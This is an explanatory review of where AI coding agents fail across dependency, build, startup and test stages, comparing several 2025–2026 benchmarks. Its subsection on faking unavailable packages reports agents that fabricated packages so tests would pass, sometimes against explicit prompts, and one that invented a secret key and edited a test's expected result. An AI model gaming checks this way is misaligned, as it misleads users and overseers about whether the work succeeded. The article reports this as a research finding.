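# Where AI coding agents fail on long software tasks: dependency, configuration and runtime errors compared

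## The stages between a code change and a running program

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a software task or gives up. Before anyone can test a changed program, tools have to install its outside libraries, compile the code and package the result, and the packaged program has to start. Agents fail at every one of these stages, and the failures are loosely called dependency, configuration and runtime errors. Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, now count such failures by stage. Their figures are easy to misread without some understanding of what happens at each stage.

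### Coding agents and long tasks

A language model only produces text. Other software has to turn a line of that text into a command, run it, and return the output to the model for the next round. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web-service tasks, calls this software the agent framework. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are examples. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and defines it as everything in the agent except the model, while *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses the term "scaffold".

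Rombaut read the source code of 13 such systems and found that all those that let the model choose its own actions also let it read, search, edit and execute code. The systems otherwise differ widely. According to Barbaste and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the command line, whereas Claude Code provides 43 tools. Scores depend on the framework as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5, a model released in August 2025, inside OpenHands, it solved about half of their tasks, but inside mini-SWE-agent it solved fewer than a fifth.

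A task can be long because it touches many files. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on moving Java applications from one application framework (the ready-made code a program is built on) to another. The median task involves 11 files and 370 added or removed lines, and the largest involves more than 200 files and 14,000 lines. A typical task in SWE-bench, an older benchmark of bug reports from real projects, requires changing fewer than 100 lines in one file.

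Even those smaller tasks take many steps, where a step is one action by the agent and its result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps on SWE-bench and 33 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with some attempts reaching 200. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are far longer. Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

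Long tasks are probably hard because later work depends on earlier work, more than because of the amount of work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents 5 to 15 requests in a row on one program, each with a time limit of two to four hours. The agent started each new request from the code it had left behind, including any mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models in November 2026, completed the whole series in 18.5% of its attempts, and no model completed 38 of the 69 tasks. Getting a single change to run also takes a series of dependent steps, on a smaller scale.

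### From source code to a running service

For example, a small Java web service might store notes in a database and return them over the internet. Someone asks an agent to let users download a note as a PDF. The agent writes code that calls an existing PDF library instead of drawing the pages itself.

That library is a dependency, which means outside code that the program needs. The agent adds its name and version to the manifest, the file that lists the project's dependencies. In projects that use Maven, a common Java build tool, the manifest is `pom.xml`. Maven reads it and downloads the library from an online repository. This step, called dependency resolution, leaves a set of library files on disk. If the agent wrote a version that was never published, Maven stops with the error "Could not find artifact", followed by the name and version.

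The PDF library will have dependencies of its own, perhaps a font library and an image library. Maven also fetches these transitive dependencies, however many levels down they go. Eventually, two of them will require different versions of the same library. Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* says that Maven uses the version closest to the project in the dependency tree. Suppose the service needs B, B needs C, and C needs D 2.0. The service also needs E, which needs D 1.0. Maven picks D 1.0 because the path through E is shorter. Resolution succeeds, but C now has to work with an older version of D than the one it declares.

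A manifest can also accept any recent version of a library, so two installations a month apart may produce different programs. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions chosen. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, writes one automatically. According to npm's documentation page *package-lock.json*, the file describes the whole tree of packages, so later installations reproduce it even if newer versions have appeared.

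Once the libraries are in place, the compiler translates the source code into instructions that the Java runtime can execute. It also checks that every name in the code refers to something that exists and that the parts of the code are compatible. If a check fails, it prints a message such as "error: cannot find symbol", with the file and line. Python has no comparable check before a program runs, so a misspelled function name can go unnoticed until execution reaches that line.

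The next stage is packaging, in which Maven gathers the compiled code and any other files the program needs into a single archive, the JAR. Many teams then put the JAR into a container image, which bundles the program with the Java runtime and the parts of the operating system it relies on, so that it runs the same way on any machine. A container is a running copy of that image. The instructions for building the image are in a short text file, the Dockerfile. The sample Dockerfile that Yang and colleagues show to agents is for a Python project. It starts from a ready-made image, installs a database package, copies in the project, installs the Python libraries and names the command that launches the program. If a Dockerfile includes an instruction to copy a missing file, the build stops with a message such as "COPY failed: file not found".

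The build consists of dependency resolution, compilation and packaging, and its output, a JAR or a container image, is called the artifact. According to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Build Lifecycle*, Maven runs its phases in a fixed order, so requesting the package phase also runs every phase before it. These include unit tests, which check pieces of the code without starting the service.

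Then someone has to launch the artifact. At startup the service reads its configuration, the settings kept outside the program logic, such as where the database is, which files to load, and which port to listen on. A port is a numbered endpoint through which a machine accepts connections. If startup succeeds, the running process reports that it is ready. If the database address is wrong, the log will show something like "Connection to localhost:5432 refused", where 5432 is the port at which the service looked for its database. Sometimes there is no clear message, and the launch times out.

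Benchmarks often call this stage deployment, but Maven's "deploy" phase copies the finished package to a shared repository without starting it. An agent's log can therefore contain a successful "deploy" for a service that has never run.

Nobody can check whether the PDF feature works until the service is running. A behavioural test then requests a note as a PDF from outside the service, as a user would, and compares the response with the expected one. Typical failures are "404 Not Found", which means that the service offers nothing at that address, and "expected 200 but was 500", where 200 is the web's code for success and 500 means that something broke inside the service.

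### Where a mistake is made and where it shows

An attempt can fail at a different stage from the one where the agent made its mistake. Each entry in a Maven manifest has a scope, which determines when the library is available. The "provided" scope is for libraries that the server running the program will supply. If the agent picks this scope for the PDF library, which no server supplies, the code will compile, but the program will fail when it tries to use the library.

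Apache Maven makes a "provided" library available for compilation and unit tests, but not when the program runs. Dependency resolution, compilation and unit tests therefore all succeed, and Maven produces a JAR. When the program tries to load the PDF library, it crashes with "NoClassDefFoundError", Java's error for code that was present at compilation but is missing at runtime. The crash comes at startup if the service loads the library immediately, or when a user first requests a PDF if it loads the library on demand. A wrong word written in the manifest at the first stage thus causes a failure only at the fourth or fifth.

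That failure can be called either a dependency error or a runtime error, because the first term describes the cause and the second describes when the error appears. A dependency error occurs when outside code is missing or present in the wrong version, and a configuration error occurs when a setting is wrong. A runtime error is any error that appears once the program is executing, including the late effects of dependency and configuration mistakes. If errors are sorted strictly by cause, the only ones left in the runtime category are faults in the program's own logic, such as PDF code that breaks on an empty note.

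Published tallies classify failures differently. Yang and colleagues sort by cause, and their category "Dependency Missing" covers both missing language packages and missing system libraries. Pavuluri and colleagues sort first by the stage at which the attempt stopped. They list dependency resolution as a kind of build failure and put "NoClassDefFoundError" under deployment, grouped with database faults. A missing PDF library would therefore count as a dependency error in the first study and a deployment failure in the second.

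Sorting failures by stage can even put one cause in two categories within a single study. A recurring mistake in SCARFBENCH is a service that listens on port 9080 while the tests call port 8080. Pavuluri and colleagues give it as an example of both a deployment failure and a test failure. Similarly, a small number next to "dependency resolution" in such a table means only that few attempts stopped while Maven was fetching libraries, and more attempts may have had something wrong with their libraries.

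### Counting failures stage by stage

Most of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from gated scoring, used by both SCARFBENCH and ABC-Bench, in which an attempt that fails one stage gets no credit for any later one. The rule is practical because nobody can send requests to a service that never started, but it hides how good the rest of the agent's code is. An agent that writes flawless PDF code but mistypes one version number scores zero for behaviour, the same as an agent that writes nothing.

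Other benchmarks try to recover some of that lost information. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades subtasks separately, on the grounds that a single final verdict shows little about how far an agent got. Zeng and colleagues score every request in a chain even when an earlier one received no credit. Neither approach removes the need for a successful build. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* rebuild the program from the agent's source code before testing it, so a request still fails if the resulting code does not compile.

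Two simple quantities describe gated results. Let N(0) be the number of attempts, and N(k) the number that pass stage k, which under gating means that they also passed every stage before it. The conditional pass rate of stage k is the share of attempts that pass it among those that reached it:

N(k) / N(k−1)

The share of all attempts lost at stage k is:

(N(k−1) − N(k)) / N(0)

Here is an invented example with 100 attempts.

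| Stage | Attempts that pass | Conditional pass rate | Share of all attempts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency resolution | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Compilation | 72 | 90% | 8% |
| Packaging | 68 | 94% | 4% |
| Startup | 34 | 50% | 34% |
| Behavioural tests | 17 | 50% | 17% |

Half of the attempts that reach startup fail there, and the same is true of the behavioural tests. But startup eliminates twice as many attempts, because twice as many reach it. Dependency resolution has a much higher pass rate than the tests and still eliminates more attempts, 20 against 17. The last column is therefore the one to use when deciding which problem to fix first, while the conditional rate in the column before it shows how hard a stage is for the attempts that reach it. The conditional rates multiply to the overall success rate, here 17%, and the losses add up to the remaining 83%.

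Yang and colleagues use the conditional rate with two stages. The first rate is the share of all tasks whose service builds and starts, and the second is the share of those tasks that pass every functional test. They view the second rate as isolating coding skill from trouble with the environment, but it does so only partly, because the attempts that reach the tests are not a random sample. A model that can set up only the simplest projects will have its coding judged only on those. A high conditional rate at a late stage may depend as much on which attempts reached that stage as on the agent's ability there.

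Real data are also coarser than the invented table. In ABC-Bench, the first stage runs from writing the Dockerfile to a started service, so failures from a missing library and from a bad startup setting are counted together. SCARFBENCH separates the build from startup, but its "compile" stage includes fetching dependencies and packaging. SCARFBENCH's main test figure is the share of individual tests passed, with services that never started scored as zero. Dividing that figure by the share of services that started does not give a conditional pass rate in the sense above, because an attempt that passes half of its tests raises the figure without passing the stage.

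## Which stage stops agents most often

The stage that stops agents most often varies between benchmarks. Agents that get little help with an unfamiliar setup mostly fail to produce a build. With good instructions or a stronger model, more attempts get past the build, and more of the failures occur at startup or in the behavioural tests. When the environment is set up for them, most failures come from incomplete or incorrect code changes. The stage-by-stage numbers come mainly from three benchmarks published between January and June 2026, each of which separates the stages differently.

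### Moving Java applications between frameworks

SCARFBENCH has the most detailed counts. Pavuluri and colleagues chose 34 Java applications and had experts write each one in three application frameworks, Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. An agent receives a working version in one framework and has to produce an equivalent in another. Each application gives six ordered pairs of frameworks, for a total of 204 tasks. Of these, 174 use a small application that isolates one concern, such as storing data or handling web requests. The other 30 use a whole application, such as a stock-trading service or a veterinary clinic's records system.

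The grading software, which agents never see, rebuilds the migrated code in a container, launches it, waits for the signal that the service is ready, and then sends it requests. An application could enter the benchmark only after the experts' own three versions of it passed all the tests, so every task has a known solution.

Five agents attempted each task twice, once with all the instructions in a single long prompt and once with a folder of migration guides written for the task's pair of frameworks. The guides changed which stage was the main obstacle. The table shows three agents' results on the small applications, as percentages of 174 attempts. The two loss columns are calculated from the compile and start rates, and "compile" means the whole build.

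| Agent | Guides | Compile | Start | Lost at build | Lost at startup | Individual tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | No | 27% | 10% | 73% | 17% | 3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 79% | 52% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 17% | 7% | 83% | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 87% | 61% | 13% | 26% | 15% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | No | 21% | 10% | 79% | 11% | 6% |
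| OpenCode with GLM-5.1 | Yes | 72% | 52% | 28% | 20% | 14% |

Without guides, nearly three quarters of Codex's attempts failed at the build. With guides, more failed at startup than at the build. About two thirds of its guided builds started, compared with just over a third of the unguided ones, but startup failures still rose because almost three times as many attempts reached that stage. Gemini CLI's failures shifted in the same way. With guides, OpenCode still failed more often at the build than at startup.

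Codex's 14% in the last column is a share of individual tests, not of migrations. Only one migration in the whole study passed all its tests. If a single failed test counts as stopping an attempt, the behavioural tests stopped almost all of the 52% of Codex's guided attempts that got past startup, which is more than the build and startup stages stopped together.

This is a strict standard, because a small application typically has around ten tests and failing one of them can fail the whole attempt. But near misses cannot have been very common. Dividing 14% by 52% suggests that Codex's running services passed about a quarter of their tests. This is a rough estimate, because applications have different numbers of tests and Pavuluri and colleagues count a missing test result as zero. They also attribute many of the test failures to network or infrastructure trouble rather than wrong program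 logic.

Whole applications are harder to start than small ones. Some need several containers running together, such as the service, its database and a message broker that passes messages between its parts. Gemini CLI with guides compiled 16 of the 30 whole-application tasks (53%) and started 2 (7%). The build and startup each stopped 14 attempts, but only 16 attempts reached startup, so the failure rate there was much higher. One in eight of the successful builds started, compared with about seven in ten of the same agent's guided builds on the small applications.

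With 30 attempts per agent, a single success changes an agent's rate by more than three percentage points, so most differences between agents on the whole applications are too small to interpret. The exception is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which started 12 of the 30, while the other four agents started 2 or 3 each.

#### The effect of the target framework

An agent's chance of getting past the build also depends on the framework it is migrating the application to. Pavuluri and colleagues report that 57% of migrations to Jakarta EE failed at the compile stage, compared with 13% and 28% for the other two targets. Combining their results for each direction of migration in runs with guides gives a similar rate for Jakarta EE, 54%. The rate was higher without guides, with about four in five of the small applications moving from Quarkus to Jakarta EE failing to compile.

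Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that Jakarta EE's conventions for packaging and server configuration differ most from what the models have learned. That would explain a concentration of failures at the build, but agents also failed at later stages. Claude Code with guides compiled 59% of the small applications it moved to Jakarta EE but started none of them. Gemini CLI compiled 79% of the small applications it moved there from Quarkus and started 66%, but these migrations passed only 8% of their tests.

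The paper also reports that 2% of migrations to Jakarta EE pass the behavioural tests, compared with 12% for Spring and 14% for Quarkus. These figures must also be shares of individual tests rather than of migrations, since only one migration passed every test.

#### A mismatch in Claude Code's build rates

The table above leaves out Claude Code because its published compile rates are inconsistent. In the overall results, its guided compile rate is 93% for small applications and 87% for whole ones, but averaging the six directions gives about 69% and 63%. The startup rates are the same in both places, at 28% and 40%, so the discrepancy is limited to the compile rates.

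The difference changes which stage appears to have stopped Claude Code more often on whole applications. An 87% compile rate would mean that 13% of its attempts failed at the build and 47% at startup, while a 63% rate would mean that 37% failed at the build and 23% at startup. Qwen CLI has smaller gaps of around six points. For Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, the guided rates match the averages to within rounding.

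### Setting up and starting a web service

ABC-Bench tasks require a smaller code change than SCARFBENCH tasks, in which the agent has to rework most of an application. Yang and colleagues made each ABC-Bench task by taking a working web service from a public code repository and removing the code that handles one group of requests. The agent has to write the missing code from a description. In 92 of the 224 tasks, the researchers also removed the environment setup files, so the agent must also write a Dockerfile that installs everything the service needs and launches it.

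The grading software builds the image, starts the service in a separate container and sends it requests. Each model attempted each task three times inside OpenHands.

On the 92 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) produced a service that built and started in about 78% of attempts. About 80% of those services passed every functional test. Roughly 22% of attempts therefore failed before the tests and 16% failed during them, a fairly even split.

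GPT-5's failures were much less evenly spread across the stages. More than half of its attempts failed before there was a running service to test. Fewer than 10% of all its attempts failed in the tests, because more than 80% of the services that ran passed them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same pattern. Fewer than a fifth of the attempts by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached the tests.

Yang and colleagues conclude that environment configuration is the main bottleneck and that it hides how well these models can program. The first conclusion seems right for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The second is less certain, because the services that started are not a random sample. If GPT-5 had got all 92 services running, its test pass rate might well have been lower than 80%.

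GPT-5's low startup rate is odd because an agent based on GPT-5 built the benchmark, and it had to get each service running before the service could become a task. Selection explains part of this, since Yang and colleagues kept only the projects where that agent succeeded. But the result also suggests that GPT-5 can complete many of the failed setups, though not on every attempt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results weaken the idea that setup makes the benchmark hard in general. Multiplying its two rates gives about 62% on the tasks that include environment setup. It scored 63.2% across all 224 tasks, so it must have scored close to 64% on the 132 tasks with a prepared environment. Those tasks may be harder in other ways, but a ready environment did not give this model an obvious advantage.

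Services that ran did far better on their tests in ABC-Bench than in SCARFBENCH, where almost none passed them all. Most of this difference is probably due to the size of the change the agent has to make. In ABC-Bench the agent restores one missing part of a service that otherwise works, and the tests focus on that part. In SCARFBENCH it rewrites the application for another framework, and the tests cover everything a user can observe.

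### Getting published research software to run

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests only the setup, without asking the agent to add a new feature. The agent receives a research paper, its published code and a new cloud machine running Ubuntu Linux. It has to install and build whatever it needs to run one of the paper's experiments. Machines for tasks that need a graphics processor come without graphics drivers, and the agent may not use Docker.

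The 51 tasks come from machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. The papers date from 2008 to 2025, so some of the code requires compilers and libraries that are long out of date. Each task has its own time limit, between 10 and 60 minutes. Wang and colleagues wrote a setup script for every task and confirmed that it worked on a new machine.

Five models attempted each task once in OpenHands, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 51.0% of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 47.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27.5%, Grok 4.20 in 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini in 7.8%.

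A hidden program decides whether a run has succeeded by executing a short version of the experiment on the machine the agent leaves behind. It first scans the output for common errors, such as a missing package or a crash. If it finds none, it makes checks specific to the paper, for example that the experiment has written the expected files. The failures fell into these groups:

| Where the grading program detected the failure | Failed runs | Share of failures | Share of all 255 runs |
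|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency error | 32 | 18% | 13% |
| Compilation error | 5 | 3% | 2% |
| Runtime crash | 45 | 25% | 18% |
| Check specific to the paper | 99 | 55% | 39% |

The table shows very few compilation failures and only some dependency failures, but agents may have trouble with both more often than these counts suggest. The table records where the grading program detected each failure, and the cause may lie earlier.

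One of the tasks uses AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task with little compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's small library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The grading program then ran the paper's real training script on 64 examples for three steps, but the script stopped because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. This would ordinarily count as a dependency error, but it is among the 99 failures in the last row because the scan for common errors missed it.

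Wang and colleagues also had a second agent inspect the failed machines for causes. At least one model failed on 50 of the 51 tasks. Problems with packages or their versions appeared in 41 of those 50 tasks, and problems building compiled components also appeared in 41. Most failed builds probably show up later as other errors, which would explain why there were only 5 compilation errors. If the agent cannot compile a program and leaves the machine without it, the grading program will probably report a missing file or a crash.

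The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, though. 41 is the number of tasks on which at least one failed run had the problem. The inspecting agent also listed secondary problems as well as the main cause, and Wang and colleagues sorted its reports by keyword. The diagnosis shows that dependency and build problems were widespread among the tasks, but not how many of the 181 runs failed because of them.

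The pooled counts are also weighted towards the weakest models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok 4.20, which produced 92 of the 181 failures. Both often stopped early, a common cause of failure in this benchmark. A table of GPT-5.3-Codex's 25 failures alone could look quite different.

### When the environment is ready-made

In most coding benchmarks, agents don't have to set up the environment. Benchmark creators prepare a container in which the project already builds and its tests run, and the agent only changes the code.

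Preparing such containers is difficult. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a program to generate Dockerfiles from the configuration files of real projects. Only about 2% of the builds worked, meaning that the project's own tests ran properly before and after a known code change. Thirty specialists then repaired what they could, which raised the share to about 8%, or around 4,000 of the roughly 50,000 code changes collected.

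The first attempt was a fixed procedure that could not react to errors, so these figures are not success rates for agents. They do show how much setup difficulty a benchmark leaves out when it provides a ready-made environment. Such a benchmark contains only projects that someone managed to get running, and those are likely to be the easier ones to set up.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2025 in such containers. Engineers had prepared an environment for each of the 731 public problems, and people had written detailed requirements for every task description. The average solution changes 107 lines in about four files. A language model read the end of each failed attempt and assigned the failure one main cause.

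In 257 of its 689 failures (37%), Claude Opus 4.1 wrote valid code that did not do what the task required. This was its most common cause of failure. Syntax errors that stopped the program from compiling or running caused another 23%. In 380 of its 541 failures, GPT-5 used its tools incorrectly and never submitted a solution. Changes to the wrong file caused 4% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures and 2% of GPT-5's. Dependency installation does not appear among the causes.

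These counts are best read as rough proportions, because the same table lists more failures for GPT-4o (789) than there are problems. It therefore cannot list exactly one failure per problem.

Newer models have been tested on much larger tasks. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) gave agents long design proposals for large programs such as the Python interpreter and the Kafka messaging system. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the codebases average 2.4 million lines. The human solutions change about 5,500 lines across 65 files. Each task runs in a prepared container without internet access, so the agent cannot install anything that is not already there.

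Peng and colleagues tested 28 working combinations of six models and five agent frameworks. Even in a ready-made environment, the best combinations, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, completed only 14% of the long tasks. The average was 3.4%.

Peng and colleagues analysed an average of about 93 failed tasks per combination and divided the blame for each one among the faults they found. Failure to find all the relevant code accounted for the largest share, equivalent to 30.9 tasks, or a third. Faulty or missing edits in code that the agent had found accounted for 25.3. Misunderstanding the request accounted for about 6 on average, and no more than 11.2 for any combination.

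Nearly all the failures attributed to not finding code were attempts that changed some of the necessary files but missed others. Excluding one combination that often ran out of time, 65% to 80% of the existing files that agents changed were files the human developers had also changed. But the agents changed only 37% to 65% of the files that the developers did.

This way of assigning blame compares the agent's changes with the human solution, so an agent that failed with a different but reasonable design might seem to have missed files it did not need. Peng and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which they gave three agents a list of the files in the human solution and a description of its interfaces (the names and formats through which parts of a program call each other). Claude Code with Opus 5 rose from 14% to 34%, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 3% to 25%, and OpenCode with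 DeepSeek V4 Flash from 1% to 17%.

Knowing where to work therefore matters a lot, although the added material also settled some design decisions. The best agent still failed two thirds of the tasks.

The size of the solutions probably explains why incomplete changes are prominent in Lolbench while wrong files are rare in SWE-Bench Pro. An agent has many more chances to overlook a file when it has to change 65 from a high-level proposal, as in Lolbench, than when it has to change four with detailed requirements, as in SWE-Bench Pro.

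Neither study has a category for a failed build. If a change does not compile, Lolbench attributes the failure to missed files, bad edits or poor checking, depending on what the agent did. SWE-Bench Pro counts some compilation failures as syntax errors. A prepared environment removes most of the work of installing dependencies, but an agent can still break the build with its own code, and these tallies do not show how often that happens.

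### Why the figures cannot simply be combined

Averaging across the benchmarks would not rank the stages reliably, because the same mistake can be classified differently in each. A library that is missing at startup counts as a startup failure in SCARFBENCH and a dependency error in ABC-Bench. Wang and colleagues could classify it as either a dependency error or a failed check specific to the paper, depending on what the log contained. In the containers of SWE-Bench Pro, the library would usually be installed already.

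The percentages are also shares of different totals. SCARFBENCH reports compile and start rates as shares of all attempted tasks. ABC-Bench does the same for its first rate, but its second is a share of the services that started. The failure percentages DeployBench publishes are shares of failed runs. A stage can account for a large share of failures simply because an agent rarely fails at other stages.

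SCARFBENCH's breakdown of errors within each stage has a similar problem. For Codex on small applications, dependency resolution accounts for 27% of build failures, and configuration and startup errors account for 34% of startup failures. These shares don't show which errors stop more attempts, because that also depends on how many attempts fail at each stage. With guides, Codex failed at the build in 21% of attempts and at startup in 27%, so the shares would correspond to about 6% and 9% of all attempts. Without guides, the failure rates were 73% and 17%, and the same shares would correspond to about 20% and 6%, reversing the order.

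The number of categories affects the ranking too. In ABC-Bench, most of GPT-5's losses on the 92 setup tasks came before the tests, yet its largest single type of error was faulty logic, with 30 cases, compared with 19 for missing files or folders. ABC-Bench counts faulty logic as one type but divides setup and build failures among several, including missing paths, missing dependencies and compilation errors. The error counts alone therefore don't show that programming is GPT-5's main weakness.

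Comparisons within one benchmark are less affected by these problems, whether they compare the same agent with and without guides or different models on the same tasks. For that reason, the shift in SCARFBENCH losses from the build to later stages is fairly solid evidence, as is the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ABC-Bench. A claim such as "startup fails more often than compilation" is much weaker without a named benchmark, agent and type of task.

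These stage counts also all come from models older than those of December 2026. ABC-Bench tested models from 2025, and the strongest ones in SCARFBENCH and DeployBench were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others from the same period. Lolbench includes the later Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives agents prepared containers, so it tests little of the setup. Build failure rates have probably fallen since these tests. If they have, a larger share of the remaining failures should now come at startup and in the behavioural tests, as happened when agents in SCARFBENCH received guides. Finding out whether the later stages have improved as quickly would require running the same tasks again with newer models.

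## Declaring and installing dependencies

A package manager such as Maven or pip stops with an error if it cannot find a package or a set of compatible versions. The agent sees the error and can try again. Other dependency mistakes, such as leaving a package out of the manifest, cause no error during installation, so counts of failed installations don't include them.

### How a package manager chooses versions

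Resolution starts from the constraints in the manifest. A constraint can be an exact version, a range such as "2.0 or later, but below 3.0", or just a package name, which allows any version. The package manager looks up the available versions in an online registry (PyPI for Python, the npm registry for JavaScript, Maven Central for Java). It picks one that fits, reads what that version requires, and does the same for those packages until there is nothing left to add.

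Conflicts arise when two packages need the same third package. Suppose a Python project needs packages A and B, and both need C, which exists in versions 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1.

| Package | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A 2.0 | C 2.0 or later |
| A 1.0 | C 1.0 or later |
| B 1.0 | C below 2.0 |

pip tries the newest A first. A 2.0 allows C 2.0 and 2.1, while B allows only C 1.0 and 1.5, so no version of C suits both. pip then goes back and tries A 1.0, which allows all four versions of C. B still rules out the two newest, and pip settles on A 1.0, B 1.0 and C 1.5.

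That solution is wrong if the agent's code calls a function added in A 2.0. If the manifest lists only "A", installation succeeds, but the program crashes when it reaches the call. If the manifest lists "A 2.0 or later", no solution exists, so pip stops with an error. The error is better for the user, although a benchmark would count it as a failure at the first stage.

Installing the packages one at a time causes a different problem. Running `pip install A` installs A 2.0 and C 2.1. Running `pip install B` next replaces C 2.1 with C 1.5, because the second command resolves only what B needs. pip prints a message about the conflict, but its exit code, which other software uses to check whether a command worked, still indicates success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that Repo2Run, a research agent that sets up Python projects, restores the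 machine's previous state when an exit code indicates failure. Repo2Run would therefore keep this broken combination.

Other package managers handle the same conflict differently. npm can install two copies of C, one for A and one for B. Maven keeps a single copy and normally takes the version closest to the project in the dependency tree, even if that version is incompatible with A or B.

Some packages also need system libraries, which come from the operating system's package manager rather than from PyPI. For example, compiling `psycopg2`, which connects Python programs to the PostgreSQL database, from source requires a C compiler and PostgreSQL development files. A `requirements.txt` file, the simplest kind of Python manifest, cannot list either, so the agent has to learn about them from the project's documentation or the error message.

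### Mistakes that surface after installation

A package manager can confirm that a package installed correctly, but not that it is the right version or will work with packages installed at other steps. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from DataHub, a project that combines Java services, Python tools and a web interface. At command 7, an agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node 17 comes with a release of the OpenSSL encryption library that dropped an old hashing method the web interface's build tool still needed. The installation succeeded and the failure appeared only at command 14, so undoing the latest command would have left the wrong Node version in place.

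Environments for research software often lack compiled components that the code needs. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) tests whether agents can prepare machines to run published research code. It describes environments that looked ready, with the dependencies installed and the graphics processor visible, but in which the project's own training script failed. The main machine learning framework was rarely missing. More often, the missing component was a specialised extension, such as `flash_attn` or the compiled part of `mmcv`.

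A setup can also work only on the agent's machine. While trying things out, an agent may install a package by hand and never add it to the manifest or the setup script. The program then runs on that machine but fails on a clean one. Li and colleagues list several such leftovers, including cached packages, temporary environment variables and commands missing from the final script. Their agent reruns the finished script in a new container to expose them.

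Even when the installer reports an error, agents don't always make good use of it. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren et al., 2026) describes Repo2Run's attempt to install a smart-home extension whose lock file contained a conflict. After repeating similar commands, the agent switched to plain pip, which installed different versions from the locked ones and led to further dependency errors. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, describes a run on the Prometheus monitoring system in which the agent kept reinstalling the Go language, changing proxy and checksum settings and clearing locks. Many of its attempts ended in timeouts or failed downloads.

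#### Faking a package that the agent cannot get

To test agents, Matter built four small Python projects that each required a package the agent had no legitimate way to install, for example because it was on a private server and the agent had no password. The correct response was to report that the setup was impossible.

SetupX, a setup agent by Zhou and colleagues, wrote a fake package in all 16 runs whose prompt did not forbid it, and the tests passed. It still wrote one in 15 of the 24 runs whose prompt explicitly forbade it. These runs used the model Qwen3.5 Plus. In a later experiment with a simpler agent, GPT-5.6 Luna also faked the package in all 16 runs without countermeasures.

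The samples are small and the projects are artificial, but Matter saw similar behaviour in a real project after he modified it so that one test depended on an unavailable secret key. The agent invented a key, created a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected result to match. A benchmark that checks only whether the tests pass would count this as a successful setup.

### Projects that agents write from scratch

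Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, studied whether agents declare the dependencies their own code needs. They gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code (Opus 4.1), Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got 300 projects. Forty prompts asked for Python, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java. Every prompt also asked for a complete list of dependencies with versions, so that the project would run on a clean machine.

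The researchers then installed only what the agent had declared, on an Ubuntu machine they reset after each project. They counted a project as a success only if it ran without repair. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) succeeded. Claude Code's success rate was 73%, Gemini's 72% and Codex's 60%.

Java had the lowest overall success rate, at 44%. Claude Code succeeded on 80% of its Java projects, compared with 28% for Gemini and 24% for Codex, so the low average is due more to Gemini and Codex than to Java.

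Only 10 of the 95 unsuccessful projects failed because of an undeclared package. Fifty had bugs in the generated code, such as wrong file paths, uninitialised variables and several files combined into one. Another 16, all from Codex and Gemini, were too malformed to process. Four had conflicts with the operating system, and 15 had other problems.

The figure of 10 is a narrow count of dependency problems, however, because Vangala and colleagues put conflicts between package versions in the "other" group and malformed Maven files among the code bugs. SCARFBENCH would record many of these as build failures. A generous count that includes the whole "other" group and the operating-system conflicts still reaches only 29 of the 95 failed projects, less than a third.

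Agents also sometimes omitted packages without causing a failure. The paper gives the share of projects with an incomplete manifest as 13% in one place and 4.3% in another. Its breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 projects, which supports the lower figure. In Python projects, agents most often omitted `lxml`, `python-dotenv` and `bcrypt`. Such a project can still run if another dependency installs the missing package, but it can break if a later version of that dependency no longer does so.

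#### Declared and installed packages

The study also compares the number of packages the agents declared with the number the programs used, including transitive dependencies, but it gives two inconsistent sets of ratios.

| Language | Projects that ran | Ratio in the paper's chart | Ratio in its formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 89.2% | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| JavaScript | 61.9% | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Java | 44.0% | 9.5 | 18.4 |

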